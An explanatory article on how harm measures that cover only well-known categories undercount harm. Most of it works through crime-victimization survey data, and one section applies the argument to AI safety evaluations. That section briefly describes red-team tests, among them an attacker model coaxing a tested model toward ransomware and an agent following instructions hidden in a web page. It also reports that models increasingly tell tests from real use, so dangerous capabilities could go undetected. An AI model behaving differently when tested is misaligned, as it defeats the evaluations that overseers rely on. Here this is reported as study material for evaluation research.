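# How AI harm evaluations limited to well-known misuse undercount harm

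## What harm evaluations measure and what they leave out

A harm evaluation estimates how much damage something does or could do. In a crime survey, interviewers ask a sample of the public what happened to them over the past few months, and statisticians scale the answers up to the whole population. In a safety test of an AI model, testers give the model requests or tasks and record how often it responds in a way that could hurt someone. Governments use survey figures to decide where money for policing and victim support goes. AI developers use test results to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions.

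Someone has to choose which harms a survey or an AI evaluation covers. Suppose interviewers ask women only whether a stranger attacked them in the past year. A woman whose husband assaulted her would truthfully answer no, and the survey would count her as having experienced no violence that year. This omission is large because people the victim already knows commit most sexual violence, according to *Potential Sources of Error*, a chapter in the National Academies' 2014 review of the main US crime survey. Now suppose a developer tests an AI model only for misuse that makes headlines, such as help with building a bioweapon or breaking into a computer network, and the model refuses every request. The test result would be the same even if the model were also giving thousands of people wrong advice about their medication. The lesson from the survey applies to AI evaluations only if the two cases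 are similar enough.

Attacks by strangers and AI help with bioweapons are both *salient categories*, the kinds of harm that get the most public attention. A salient harm may be rare or common, and it may well be the worst harm on the list. The husband in the example is a *known perpetrator*, someone the victim knew before the harm, such as a partner, relative, friend or colleague.

### Counting people, counting events, choosing what counts

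*Prevalence* is the share of a population that has experienced a harm in a stated period. If 30 adults in 1,000 were robbed last year, the prevalence of robbery was 3 percent. An *incident count* is the number of harmful events in the period, and it can include the same person several times. In *A New Measure of Prevalence for the National Crime Victimization Survey*, Berg and Tapp (2024) give the example of someone robbed twice in a year, who counts as two victimizations but only one victim. They also distinguish victimizations from incidents, since a mugger who robs two people at once commits one incident but creates two victimizations. If the same victims are attacked more often, the incident count rises while prevalence stays the same.

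Incident counts also depend on counting rules. Interviewers for the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), the large household survey that Berg and Tapp work on, record six or more similar attacks within six months as a "series" if the victim cannot tell them apart. Until 2011, the Bureau of Justice Statistics left these series out of its main annual estimates. It then began counting up to ten events per series and recalculated earlier years. This change alone raised its annual estimates of rape and sexual assault incidents by an average of 52 percent, according to the National Research Council's *Potential Sources of Error in the NCVS* (2014).

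Both measures need more than a *case record*, which is a collection of reported events with no known population behind it, such as an incident database or a company's threat report. Forty reports of chatbot scams show that such scams happen, but not what share of people fell for one.

The *scope* of a survey or evaluation is the set of harms it is meant to measure. The NCVS, for instance, covers rape, sexual assault, robbery, assault, theft, burglary and motor vehicle theft. Scope is always a choice, and often a defensible one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written for a group of more than 30 countries and international organisations, covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition addressed, and says so. A reader who mistakes a figure with a narrow scope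 for the total will underestimate the harm.

*Coverage* is the share of all relevant harm that falls within the scope. Judging it requires a *reference list* of harm categories from another source, such as a legal code or a taxonomy of AI risks. Suppose the list has four kinds of attacker (strangers, acquaintances, relatives and partners) and the survey asks only about strangers. Counted by category, coverage is 25 percent. If strangers commit only a tenth of the attacks, coverage weighted by harm is 10 percent. The *undercount factor* is the true total divided by the total that the limited measure reports, so it is ten in this invented example. Coverage here refers to harms, but survey statisticians often use the word for the people a sample can reach. For example, the National Academies' *National Crime Victimization Survey* explains that the NCVS sample excludes prison inmates and soldiers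 in barracks, whatever crimes they suffer.

### Three ways a harm goes uncounted

Survey methodologists divide answering a question into four steps: the respondent understands the question, searches her memory, judges whether what she finds fits, and forms a reply. A harm can go uncounted before the first step or during any of the four.

If a harm is outside the scope, the process never begins, because nobody asks about it. Interviewing more people reduces the random error that comes from talking to only part of the population, but even a survey of every woman in the country would contain nothing about husbands if it asked only about strangers.

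A survey can also miss a harm that is within its scope if no question brings it to mind. One NCVS screening question lists guns, knives, baseball bats, frying pans, scissors and thrown rocks before rape. The National Academies panel imagines a respondent whose date held her down, without a weapon, after they had been drinking. She may think the question is about armed attacks and answer no. The survey's designers try to counter this with memory cues. One begins, "People often don't think of incidents committed by someone they know," and the interviewer then lists colleagues, neighbours, friends and relatives.

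This second failure overlaps with the first, because a survey's questions can leave out a harm that its definition includes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' published definition of rape includes psychological coercion, but the screening question gives respondents little more than the word "rape". The panel calls this mismatch a serious specification error, meaning that the questions measure a different concept from the intended one.

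Finally, the respondent may understand the question, remember the event, recognise that it fits, and still not disclose it. The panel's example is a woman who recalls a rape at knifepoint and answers no. She may fear reprisal, not want to get the man into trouble, or be answering while he is in the next room. The screening form has boxes only for yes and no, not for a refusal, so her answer probably goes into the data as a real absence of crime.

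Anyone can spot a gap in a survey's scope by reading the questionnaire, but to find harms that respondents did not recall or disclose, researchers have to change the wording or the setting and see whether the answers change. Surveys can also overcount, because respondents sometimes "telescope", placing an older crime inside the period the interviewer asked about. The National Research Council panel therefore refused to assume that "bigger is better" when surveys disagreed.

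### What an AI evaluation suite is

An *evaluation suite* is the set of tests that a developer or outside body runs on an AI model to judge its safety. The developer usually publishes the results in a *system card*, a document released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 is a typical recent example and runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outsiders for some. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to produce working cyberattacks.

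The simplest tests consist of a single message. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, along with harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects to check that the model did not refuse those too. Longer tests simulate a conversation. Policy experts describe a fictitious user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second AI model plays that user over many turns. Anthropic's test for covert influence campaigns has 16 such scenarios, with ten conversations each. Other tests give tasks to *agents*, AI systems that act on a computer as well as talk. In one of these, set in a sealed environment, an attacking model gets up to 400 calls to coax the tested model into helping with something such as ransomware.

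Testers judge outcomes differently depending on the task. In the ransomware case, a program can check whether the attacker reached its goal. For conversations, testers need a *rubric*, a written set of grading criteria, and some rubrics are stricter than others. In the influence test, partial help toward a harmful end counts as harmful. Anthropic deliberately grades the single-message tests conservatively. When the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely, the answer could count against the model even if it discouraged drug use.

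The usual summary figure is a *failure rate*, the share of test prompts or tasks on which a model behaves unsafely. Anthropic publishes the opposite figure, the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly. For Fable 5.1 this was 94.67 percent when testers reached the model directly, with no extra instructions, so the failure rate was 5.33 percent. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions to each conversation, the same model's failure rate was 0.47 percent. A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, tested on a particular collection of prompts.

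A test's failure rate also doesn't show how common harm is in ordinary use. Estimating that would require knowing how often real users make such requests and how often an unsafe answer leads to an injury, and a test measures neither. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that error rates on its main set of test conversations do not represent average traffic, because it built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. It adds a similar warning to its tests for users under 18. A model that often fails on hard prompts may cause very little harm in ordinary use, and one that rarely fails may cause a great deal if enough people use it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results from before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

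AI tests have no victims to interview, so the reasons surveys miss respondents' experiences apply only loosely. Testers can leave a harm out of the suite, or include it but write prompts that fail to bring the behaviour out. For instance, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set as a conversation went on, which no single-message test could reveal. Non-disclosure also has a rough counterpart in AI testing. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

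### Who gets hurt, and whether anyone meant it

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from wide deployment across society. A slightly different division is more useful for showing what tests leave out. *Deliberate misuse* means using an AI system to do harm, such as through fraud, blackmail, cyberattacks or weapons. *Harm without a bad actor* covers wrong advice, unreliable systems and emotional dependence, as when a lonely person comes to rely on a companion app and sees less of other people. *Harm to third parties* falls on people who never used the system.

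The last group cuts across the other two, so one cannot simply add the three together:

| | The person harmed was using the system | The person harmed was not |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody meant harm | An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the user's AI agent follows them | A student makes fake nude images of a classmate |
| Nobody meant harm | A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | A programmer installs flawed AI-written code, and customers' records leak |

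Misuse is the easiest of these to test. The tester writes a clearly harmful request, and the model passes if it declines. Where there is no bad actor, refusal is often the wrong answer, and someone has to decide what a good answer would be. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic wrote artificial messages of three kinds: some clearly alarming, some harmless (a question about prevention research, for example) and some ambiguous, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. OpenAI uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger typically isn't clear from any single message. Dependence is even harder to test because it may build up over months of replies that each look kind and sensible. Harm to third parties is also hard to test because the person at risk is absent from the conversation. A grader who sees only a programmer's request and some plausible code may have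 no reason to think of the customers.

### The claim and how it could fail

An evaluation suite limited to well-known misuse understates the total harm an AI model does if any harm lies outside the suite, which is almost trivial. The more interesting claim is that the omitted harm is large, and that people who see a good score on the suite wrongly conclude that the model does little harm.

The claim could be false in that form. Anthropic's system card has sections on mental health and political bias as well as on weapons and hacking, so the premise that developers test only for well-known misuse may be partly wrong. Well-known misuse may also account for most of the harm once severity is considered, since a single engineered epidemic could do more harm than a vast amount of bad advice. Or the untested harms may rise and fall with the tested ones, in which case a narrow set of evaluations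 would still be a fair guide to whether one model is safer than another.

A failure rate is not a count of victims, so "undercount" may not be the right word for what goes wrong. Crime researchers could ask people the questions that had been left out and see how many more victims they found, but the evidence for AI is likely to be less direct. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on prevalence and severity remain limited even for scams and fake intimate images, which they regard as well documented.

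## The arithmetic of a left-out category

Crime researchers have counts that AI researchers mostly lack, so violent crime is the easiest place to see how large an omission can get. Suppose T violent incidents happen in a country in one year, and a survey's scope takes in only M of them. The measured share is s = M/T, which is the survey's coverage counted in incidents. The undercount factor follows directly:

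undercount factor = T/M = 1/s

If the measured categories hold half of all incidents, the survey's total must be multiplied by 2 to get the true total. If they hold 90 percent, the factor is only about 1.1, and if they hold 5 percent, it is 20. The factor is also harder to estimate when the share is small. If the share is known only to be between 5 and 10 percent, the factor could be anywhere from 10 to 20, whereas a share between 85 and 90 percent gives a factor between about 1.1 and 1.2.

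The formula assumes that the survey counts accurately within its scope and that every incident belongs to exactly one category. Sorting incidents by attacker mostly meets the second condition, since an incident fits two categories only when different kinds of attacker, such as a husband and a stranger, act together.

### Attacks by strangers in England and Wales

Walby, Towers and Francis (2014), in *Mainstreaming domestic and gender-based violence into sociology and the criminology of violence*, reanalysed the 2011/12 Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large household survey formerly called the British Crime Survey. They counted assaults and sexual offences together and sorted them by the victim's relationship to the attacker. "Domestic" means current and former partners, relatives and other household members. "Acquaintance" means anyone else the victim knew at least by sight. The last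 two rows of the table are calculated from their estimates.

| Violent incidents, 2011/12 (thousands) | Against women | Against men |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 419 | 170 |
| Acquaintance | 760 | 801 |
| Stranger | 238 | 782 |
| Total | 1,417 | 1,753 |
| Strangers' share of the total | 17% | 45% |
| Undercount factor if the survey counts only strangers | 6.0 | 2.2 |

A survey that asked only about strangers would miss five in six incidents against women and a little over half of those against men. Because these shares differ, the survey would also distort the comparison between the sexes. The full count has 1.2 incidents against men for every one against women, but the stranger-only count has 3.3. In general, the ratio from a limited survey is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the shares of incidents it captures for each group, here 1.24 × (0.446/0.168). If strangers had committed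 the same share of incidents against both sexes, the comparison would have been correct, however small that share was.

A survey that asked only about domestic violence would err in the opposite direction, finding about 2.5 incidents against women for every one against men. Walby and colleagues argue that the usual view of violence as something men mainly do to other men is wrong partly because it overlooks attacks by people the victim knows.

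The factor of 6.0 depends heavily on what "stranger" means. Of the 760,000 acquaintance incidents against women, 265,000 involved a client or member of the public whom the woman had met through work. Counting them as strangers would raise the stranger share to 35 percent and cut the factor to 2.8. Another 224,000 involved young people from the local area, though that estimate rests on fewer than 50 cases. Counting them as strangers too would cut the factor to 1.9. However, the survey probably undercounts domestic violence. Nearly four times as many people disclosed it when they could type their answers privately into a computer, and a larger domestic total would raise the factor.

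The size of the undercount also depends on how repeated attacks are counted. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the survey's results, counted at most five incidents from any series of similar attacks on one person. Walby and colleagues removed this cap, and the table uses their uncapped figures. For assaults on both sexes together, strangers account for 42 percent of incidents with the cap and 33 percent without it, so removing the cap raises the full count from 2.4 to 3.1 times the stranger-only count. The estimate for acquaintances doubled, while the estimate for strangers rose by only about a quarter, because people the victim knows are more likely to attack repeatedly.

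### Counting people instead of incidents

Prevalence needs a correction, because one person can be a victim in several categories. Suppose that, out of 1,000 women, strangers have attacked 100 and people they knew have attacked 300, and that 60 women belong to both groups. Adding 100 and 300 counts those 60 women twice. The number of victims is 340, and a stranger-only survey, which finds 100, has an undercount factor of 3.4 rather than 4. Writing A for the victims whom the survey finds, B for the victims in the omitted category and "both" for the women in both groups:

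undercount factor = (A + B − both)/A

Researchers often don't know the overlap, but they can set limits on it. It can't be smaller than zero or larger than the smaller group, so in this example the total is between 300 and 400 and the factor is between 3 and 4. Overlap always lowers the factor for prevalence, because the survey has already counted some of the women whom other men attacked when it asked about strangers. Overlap doesn't reduce the undercount of incidents, because if a stranger and a husband both assaulted a woman, the survey counts her as one victim but misses every assault by her husband.

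### The worldwide estimates

The World Health Organization's *Violence against women prevalence estimates, 2023* (2025) estimates that 682 million women aged 15 and over have ever experienced physical or sexual violence from a husband or male partner. Some 263 million have experienced sexual violence from someone else since the age of 15. About 840 million have experienced one or both. The first two figures add up to 945 million, so roughly 105 million women must be in both groups.

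A survey limited to sexual violence by non-partners would find 263 million women and miss 577 million, undercounting victims by a factor of 3.2. Counting women who experienced both partner and non-partner violence twice would raise that factor to 3.6. A survey limited to violence by partners would miss 158 million women, an undercount by a factor of 1.2.

The overlap is a rough figure because it is the remainder after subtracting large, uncertain numbers. WHO's range for the prevalence of non-partner sexual violence, 6.4 to 11.0 percent, spans about 150 million women, more than the overlap itself. The percentages also give a different overlap from the counts. WHO puts the prevalence of partner violence at 24.7 percent, non-partner sexual violence at 8.2 percent and at least one of the two at 30.4 percent, which leaves an overlap of 2.5 percent, or some 70 to 80 million women. The results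 differ because the 24.7 percent is a share of women who have ever had a partner, while the 8.2 percent is a share of all women.

The two groups also count different kinds of violence. For partners, WHO counts both physical violence, such as slapping or choking, and sexual violence. For everyone else it counts only sexual violence, so a woman whose father beats her, or whom a mugger stabs, is in neither group. "Non-partner" includes relatives, friends, acquaintances and people in authority as well as strangers, so the factor of 3.2 doesn't measure the effect of asking only about strangers. A survey that asked only about sexual violence by strangers would find fewer than 263 million victims, and dividing the same total by that smaller number would give a higher factor.

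Some of the surveys behind the estimates also undercount the overlap. The Demographic and Health Surveys, the main source for low- and middle-income countries, until recently recorded non-partner sexual violence only if a non-partner had committed the first act of sexual violence against the woman. A woman raped by her husband and later by a neighbour would be recorded only as a victim of her husband. She is still among the 840 million, but is missing from both the non-partner count and the overlap. As WHO's *New brief highlights gaps and recommendations for improving violence data on women* (2026) points out, other surveys ask about sexual violence only if a woman has had a partner. Those surveys miss women who have never had a partner and were attacked by non-partners, which lowers the combined total as well.

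The factor also depends on the period measured. In the past year, partners harmed about 316 million women, while 2.4 percent of women, or roughly 77 million, experienced sexual violence from someone else. A survey of non-partner sexual violence alone would undercount the women harmed by a factor of 4.1 to 5.1, depending on how many experienced both, compared with 3.2 over a lifetime. WHO cautions that past-year figures for non-partner violence often come from small samples.

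Leaving out a category can also reverse comparisons between regions, as it did the comparison between men and women. Among women aged 15 to 49, lifetime non-partner sexual violence is more common in Europe and Northern America than in sub-Saharan Africa (12.0 percent against 7.2 percent), but partner violence is less common (22.2 percent against 31.9 percent). Someone with only the non-partner figures would probably get the order of the two regions wrong. Part of the non-partner gap may reflect differences in disclosure, since WHO thinks women disclose sexual violence more readily in more gender-equal societies.

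### When the omitted part moves differently

A constant omission does no damage to a trend. If strangers commit a fifth of all attacks every year, a stranger-only survey is always five times too low, but its percentage changes are correct. The trend goes wrong when the omitted incidents grow or shrink at a different rate from the measured ones. From one year to the next,

growth of the total = s × growth of the measured part + (1 − s) × growth of the omitted part

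where s is the measured share in the starting year. If that share is a fifth, attacks by strangers fall by 5 percent and all other attacks rise by 5 percent, then violence as a whole has risen by 3 percent. The survey would report a 5 percent fall.

Something similar may have happened in England and Wales. *Is violent crime increasing or decreasing?* (Walby, Towers and Francis, 2016) analysed crime survey data from 1994 to 2013/14, again without the cap. Violence by strangers fell by about 2.4 percent a year, with no detectable turning point. Domestic violence fell by about 10 percent a year until late 2008, then rose by about 14 percent a year. Violence of all kinds fell by 5.8 percent a year until autumn 2008, then rose by 4.7 percent a year. A survey limited to violence by strangers would have shown less than half the overall rate of decline before 2008 and a continuing decline afterwards,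 while the total was rising.

The rise depends on counting every incident. With the cap of five in place, violence as a whole falls by 5.1 percent a year over the entire period, and the number of victims falls too. Walby and colleagues conclude that the increase was concentrated among people who were attacked many times, mainly women. The official reason for the cap was that a few respondents with very high counts can make the figures jump from year to year. Without the cap, the yearly totals were almost four times as volatile, so Walby and colleagues smoothed them with three-year averages. Even so, the upward trend covers only about five years.

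Francis and Walby (2025), in *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime*, found that violent crime has generally risen in police records since 2014 while falling in the survey. In 2022/23 the police recorded 2.1 million violent crimes and the survey estimated 1.0 million. Better recording by the police explains part of the divergence. The survey also leaves out people in prisons, care homes and domestic violence shelters, and only 42 percent of the households it approaches now take part. Francis and Walby call the true trend uncertain but reject the confident view that violence is falling. They estimate that there were 5.2 million violent crimes in 2022/23, about five times the survey's figure. The omitted categories contribute to that gap, as do differences in definitions and in who takes part.

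### When there is no undercount

A limited measure undercounts harm only when someone reports or reads it as covering more than its own category. The estimate of 238,000 attacks on women by strangers is six times too low only if someone presents it as the total amount of violence against women. WHO reports its two groups separately and warns that even the combined figure of 840 million leaves out other forms of violence.

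Prevalence is also not undercounted if the measured category includes every victim. If every woman harmed by a partner had also experienced sexual violence from someone else, a survey that asked only about non-partners would have found the right number of victims, though it would still have missed most of what happened to them.

The omitted share may also be too small to matter. When Walby and colleagues added sexual offences to the uncapped count of assaults, the total rose from 3.05 million to 3.17 million, so leaving them out gives an undercount factor of 1.04. That is negligible when counting violent incidents, but it matters more when estimating harm, because the formula gives a rape the same weight as a shove.

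## How victim surveys missed harm by people the victim knew

The main US crime survey covered assaults by husbands, relatives and friends from the start, but for two decades people told its interviewers about too few of them. The undercount formula leaves out this kind of error because it assumes that a survey counts accurately within its scope. In 1992 the Bureau of Justice Statistics measured part of the shortfall by running an old and a new questionnaire side by side.

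### The 1992 experiment

The survey began in 1972 as the National Crime Survey. A few years later, reviewers at the National Academy of Sciences judged it effective but wanted questions that would jog people's memories better and depend less on each respondent's idea of a crime. Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor (1997) report in *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates* that the development work showed some respondents heard too few cues to remember an incident. Others remembered it but doubted that it counted, because it had all the elements of a crime without fitting the stereotype. Kindermann and colleagues call these "gray-area" events and give crimes by family members as an example.

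The old questionnaire asked whether anyone had robbed the respondent, beaten them up, knifed them, shot at them or threatened them. A last question asked whether anyone had tried to attack them "in some other way". None mentioned rape or people the respondent knew. A woman whose boyfriend had raped her had to work out that "some other way" included rape.

The new questionnaire named grabbing, punching, choking and rape, and included an instruction to mention an attack even if respondents weren't certain it was a crime. A separate question asked about forced or unwanted sexual activity with a stranger, a casual acquaintance or someone they knew well. Other questions listed places where an attack might have happened, starting with the respondent's home. The redesign also added the cue about crimes by people the respondent knew.

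From January 1992 to June 1993, interviewers used the old questionnaire for half the sample and the new one for the other half. Both halves covered the same months, so a change in the crime rate could not explain any difference in results. In 1992, the old questionnaire recorded 19.5 violent crimes by strangers per 1,000 people and the new one recorded 26.5, a ratio of 1.4. For violence by people the victim knew, the rates were 12.8 and 22.5, a ratio of 1.8. If the two ratios are independent, the gap between them is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

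The old questionnaire had also missed many attacks by strangers. The new one found 16.7 more attacks per 1,000 people, of which 9.7 were by someone the victim knew and 7.0 were by strangers. The share of violence by known perpetrators rose from 40 to 46 percent, so strangers still committed slightly more than half of the violence against men and women combined.

Rape showed the largest change of any crime, from 0.7 to 1.8 per 1,000 people, or 2.6 times the old rate. Robbery barely changed, from 5.9 to 6.1, which is within sampling error. This gives some reassurance that the new questions didn't simply make people readier to say yes to anything, because robbery should then have gone up as well. The old questions also described robbery better than any other crime, and few people doubt that a mugging is a crime.

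The experiment cannot show which cue made the difference. The new questions were also introduced alongside more computer-assisted telephone interviewing, in which software ensures that the interviewer reads out every cue. In earlier tests, this alone had led people to mention more crimes. Kindermann and colleagues think the cues for gray-area events explain the pattern, but they say that only further analysis could confirm it. Consistent with their explanation, the new questionnaire raised the rate of unreported crimes more than the rate of crimes reported to the police (ratios of 1.8 and 1.3), and the rate of attempted crimes more than the rate of completed ones (1.6 and 1.4).

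The ratio for all violence was 1.6 for women and 1.5 for men, a smaller difference than one might expect if the old survey had mainly been missing violence against women by men they knew. The ratio varied more by income. It was 1.4 for people in households with less than $15,000 a year and between 1.8 and 1.9 for everyone else, so the old questionnaire had exaggerated how much more violence the poorest households suffered. The ratio was also higher for white respondents than for Black respondents. Kindermann and colleagues suggest that more of the violence against young Black people was robbery or something equally unmistakable, which the old questions already caught.

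### Why rape still went uncounted

Users of the survey kept complaining that it undercounted rape, partly because several other surveys had found more. The Bureau asked the National Research Council to investigate. The Council's book, *Estimating the Incidence of Rape and Sexual Assault* (2014), concludes that the survey, by then called the NCVS, was probably still undercounting rape and sexual assault. The Council's expert panel did not have the resources to measure by how much.

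The higher figures from other surveys were weak evidence on their own because those surveys differed in their definitions, populations, methods and timing. The panel therefore also examined how the NCVS worked and identified four obstacles to good measurement: the crime setting, the lack of privacy, the wording and the sample design.

Two of these matter most when the attacker is someone the victim knows. The NCVS is presented as a survey about crime, so a woman who doesn't think of what her husband did as a crime, or who never wanted the police involved, has a reason to leave it out. The panel also found that respondents had too little privacy, which it thought might be a major cause of underreporting. Interviewers try to speak to everyone aged 12 or over at an address. A man who rapes his wife may therefore be asked the same questions she is, and know what she had the chance to disclose.

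The obstacle in the wording was the term "rape", which is *crime-labelled*: it names the offence without describing it. A *behaviourally specific* question describes the act, for example by asking whether anyone used force to make the respondent have sex. The panel expected respondents to understand such questions more consistently and therefore give more complete and accurate answers.

The last obstacle, the sample design, makes the estimates imprecise more than it lowers them. Few people in a general sample have been raped in the past six months, so the annual estimate is based on a small number of interviews. The survey's estimate for 2011 was 243,800 rapes and sexual assaults, with a standard error of about 14 percent. Through sampling error alone, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 175,000 to 312,000.

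To reduce this noise, the National Research Council suggested adding people from lists where victims are common, such as police files, emergency room records and women's shelters, and weighting the answers so that the extra victims did not inflate the total. In its worked example, replacing a small part of the household sample with 955 people from police files cut the variance of the estimate by 45 percent. But this gain comes from victims the police already know about. Interviewers would still have to find other victims through the household sample, with the same problems of privacy and disclosure.

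The survey conducts seven interviews at each address over three years, and it also misses harm when people drop out early. National Research Council calculations showed that young people and women not living with a partner, two groups at higher risk of sexual violence, were among the most likely to do so.

The panel thought the wording was the only one of the four obstacles that the Bureau could readily fix without harming its measurement of other crimes. It recommended a separate survey of rape and sexual assault, with questions that describe specific behaviour and a neutral framing, such as health.

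### The second redesign

The Bureau rewrote the NCVS questions. *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* (Truman and Brotsos, 2022) describes a questionnaire with more behaviourally specific language and more prompts about rape and sexual assault. It also splits up the long lists of examples, so that respondents answer yes or no to a few at a time. The Bureau tested it between October 2019 and March 2020, aiming for 5,000 interviews with the new questionnaire and 3,000 with the old one. The new version produced higher estimated rates of both violent and property crime.

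In 2024 the Bureau repeated the 1992 experiment at full scale, randomly assigning half of the sample to each questionnaire. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports the results from the old questionnaire, and *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) includes those from the new one. The table compares them with the 1992 results. Rates are per 1,000 people, and the 2024 ratios are calculated from the two published rates.

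| | 1992: old | 1992: new | Ratio | 2024: old | 2024: new | Ratio | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape (2024: rape and sexual assault) | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Simple assault | 16.5 | 28.9 | 1.8 | 14.4 | 18.8 | 1.3 | 40% |
| Aggravated assault | 9.0 | 11.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 69% |
| Robbery | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| All violence | 32.1 | 47.8 | 1.5 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 1.2 | 48% |

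Both times, estimates rose most for rape, then for simple assault (an attack without a weapon that causes at most minor injury), while robbery stayed about the same. The estimated number of rape and sexual assault victimizations went from about 561,000 to 911,000. The questionnaire that the Bureau introduced in 1992 to correct an undercount seems to have missed a sizeable number of victimizations too.

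The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, points out that the gap between the questionnaires was generally larger for crimes that victims report to the police less often. The last column of the table, which comes from the old questionnaire, supports this. But the pattern mostly disappears with the 2023 figures, when victims reported 46 percent of rapes and sexual assaults and 42 percent of robberies.

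The size of the increase in rape is also uncertain. Splitting the sample made every estimate less precise, and the new rate of 3.2 has a standard error of 0.48. Sampling error alone could put the rate anywhere from about 2.3 to 4.1, and the old estimate also has sampling error. Truman and Tapp break down the new estimates by type of crime but not by the victim's relationship to the attacker, so their table doesn't show whether violence by known perpetrators again rose more than violence by strangers.

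Neither experiment isolates the effect of behaviourally specific wording. In 1992 the Bureau changed the words, the cues and the interviewing method, and in 2024 it changed the words, the number of prompts and the way respondents answered them. The ratios of 2.6 and 1.6 for rape therefore measure the combined effect of each set of changes. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers would have to ask one group about "rape" and another about specific acts, and keep everything else the same.

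Each redesign also meant that earlier and later figures could not be compared directly. The ICPSR's *NCVS Resource Guide* warns that figures from before and after the 1992 change need adjusting before comparison. Measured with the newest questionnaire in both years, the violent crime rate fell 10 percent, from 28.7 per 1,000 people in 2024 to 25.7 in 2025, though the fall was not statistically significant. Comparing the old questionnaire's 2024 rate of 23.3 with the new one's 2025 rate would instead show a 10 percent rise.

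### What a cap on repeated attacks removes

Even when a victim discloses everything, counting rules can exclude much of what she reported. For example, a survey might ask two women about the past six months. One reports that a stranger attacked her once. The other reports that her husband beat her every week, 26 times in all, and she can't tell the beatings apart. A full count would be 27 attacks, 4 percent of them by the stranger. The rule the Bureau used for its main estimates until 2011 would exclude all 26 beatings as a "series", leaving only the stranger's attack. The Bureau's present cap of ten would give 11 attacks, 9 percent of them by the stranger. The cap of five in England and Wales would give six attacks, 17 percent of them by the stranger.

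Partners have more chances than strangers to attack again, so caps remove more of their violence from the count. The US evidence for this is less direct than the uncapped figures for England and Wales, because the Bureau's figures sort series by type of crime rather than by the offender's relationship to the victim. According to the National Research Council, from 1993 to 1999 series made up 6.3 percent of reports of rape and sexual assault and 6.9 percent of reports of simple assault, but only 2.9 percent of reports of robbery.

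These small shares have a large effect because each series can represent many attacks. In 2009 the survey's estimate of rapes and sexual assaults was about 126,000 without the series and 306,000 with them. In 2007 the data contained no such series, so the two estimates were the same. Including the series can even change the direction of a trend. Between 2010 and 2011 the estimate rose by 15 percent without them and fell by 7 percent with them, although both changes are within sampling error.

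There are reasons for a cap besides convenience. In 2011 about 143,000 respondents represented roughly 250 million people, so a single series counted as ten could add more than 10,000 attacks to the national total. Victims of many attacks also tend to estimate the number, and one respondent reported 750 serious violent crimes in a single series. Some records labelled as series contained fewer than six incidents, perhaps because interviewers wanted to avoid filling in a separate form for each one. The panel thought the present rule was better than the old one but wanted the Bureau to find a more sophisticated way to handle extreme values. Dropping series altogether makes the estimates steadier by leaving out the people who suffer the most violence.

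### Who turns up at a hospital

Survey interviewers can reach people who have never told anyone what happened, while case records include only people who came forward or were brought in by someone else. *Missed treatment opportunities and barriers to comprehensive treatment for sexual violence survivors* (Gatuguta, Merrill and colleagues, 2018) used 543 records of sexual violence from two referral hospitals in Kenya, where more than 90 percent of survivors do not seek healthcare. It compared the patients aged 15 and over with people who had disclosed sexual violence in two national surveys.

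A current or former partner was responsible in 18.6 percent of the hospital cases for which the relationship was known, compared with 55.1 percent in the 2014 Kenya Demographic and Health Survey. Even the 18.6 percent overstates how well the hospital cases captured partner violence. In 41 of the 54 partner cases, the patient was under 18 and said the sex was consensual, and a parent who disapproved had brought them in as a victim of statutory rape. Without those cases, partners account for 13 of 250, or about 5 percent.

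Part of the gap arises because about 84 percent of the patients were single, compared with 11 percent of the survey's victims, which means far fewer patients had a spouse who could have attacked them. The second survey, the 2010 Violence Against Children Survey, covered people aged 13 to 24 and is a fairer comparison. Gatuguta and colleagues give a partner share of 50.9 percent for it, but this figure covers only 289 of the 611 victims, a number close to the 282 who said they knew the perpetrator. If strangers attacked all the others, the partner share falls to 24 percent, which is still far above 5 percent.

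Gatuguta and colleagues attribute the shortage of partner cases to stigma, women's acceptance of violence by partners and laws that did not recognise marital rape as a crime. Men were also underrepresented, making up 4 percent of the patients but 28 and 39 percent of the victims in the two surveys. Only one hospital case happened at a school, compared with 21 percent of the cases in the survey of young people.

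Strangers probably attacked a smaller share of the patients in the Kenyan hospital records than of the victims in the survey of young people, although the study reports a larger one. It gives the shares as 66 percent of patients aged 15 and over and 54 percent of victims in the survey. Its table lists 230 patients in that age group who did not know the perpetrator, but the study also reports that 387 of 538 patients of all ages did, which leaves only 151 who did not. The labels in the table were probably swapped, in which case strangers attacked 34 percent of the patients aged 15 and over. The hospitals saw too few victims of partners, and many of the patients they did see had been attacked by neighbours, friends and relatives.

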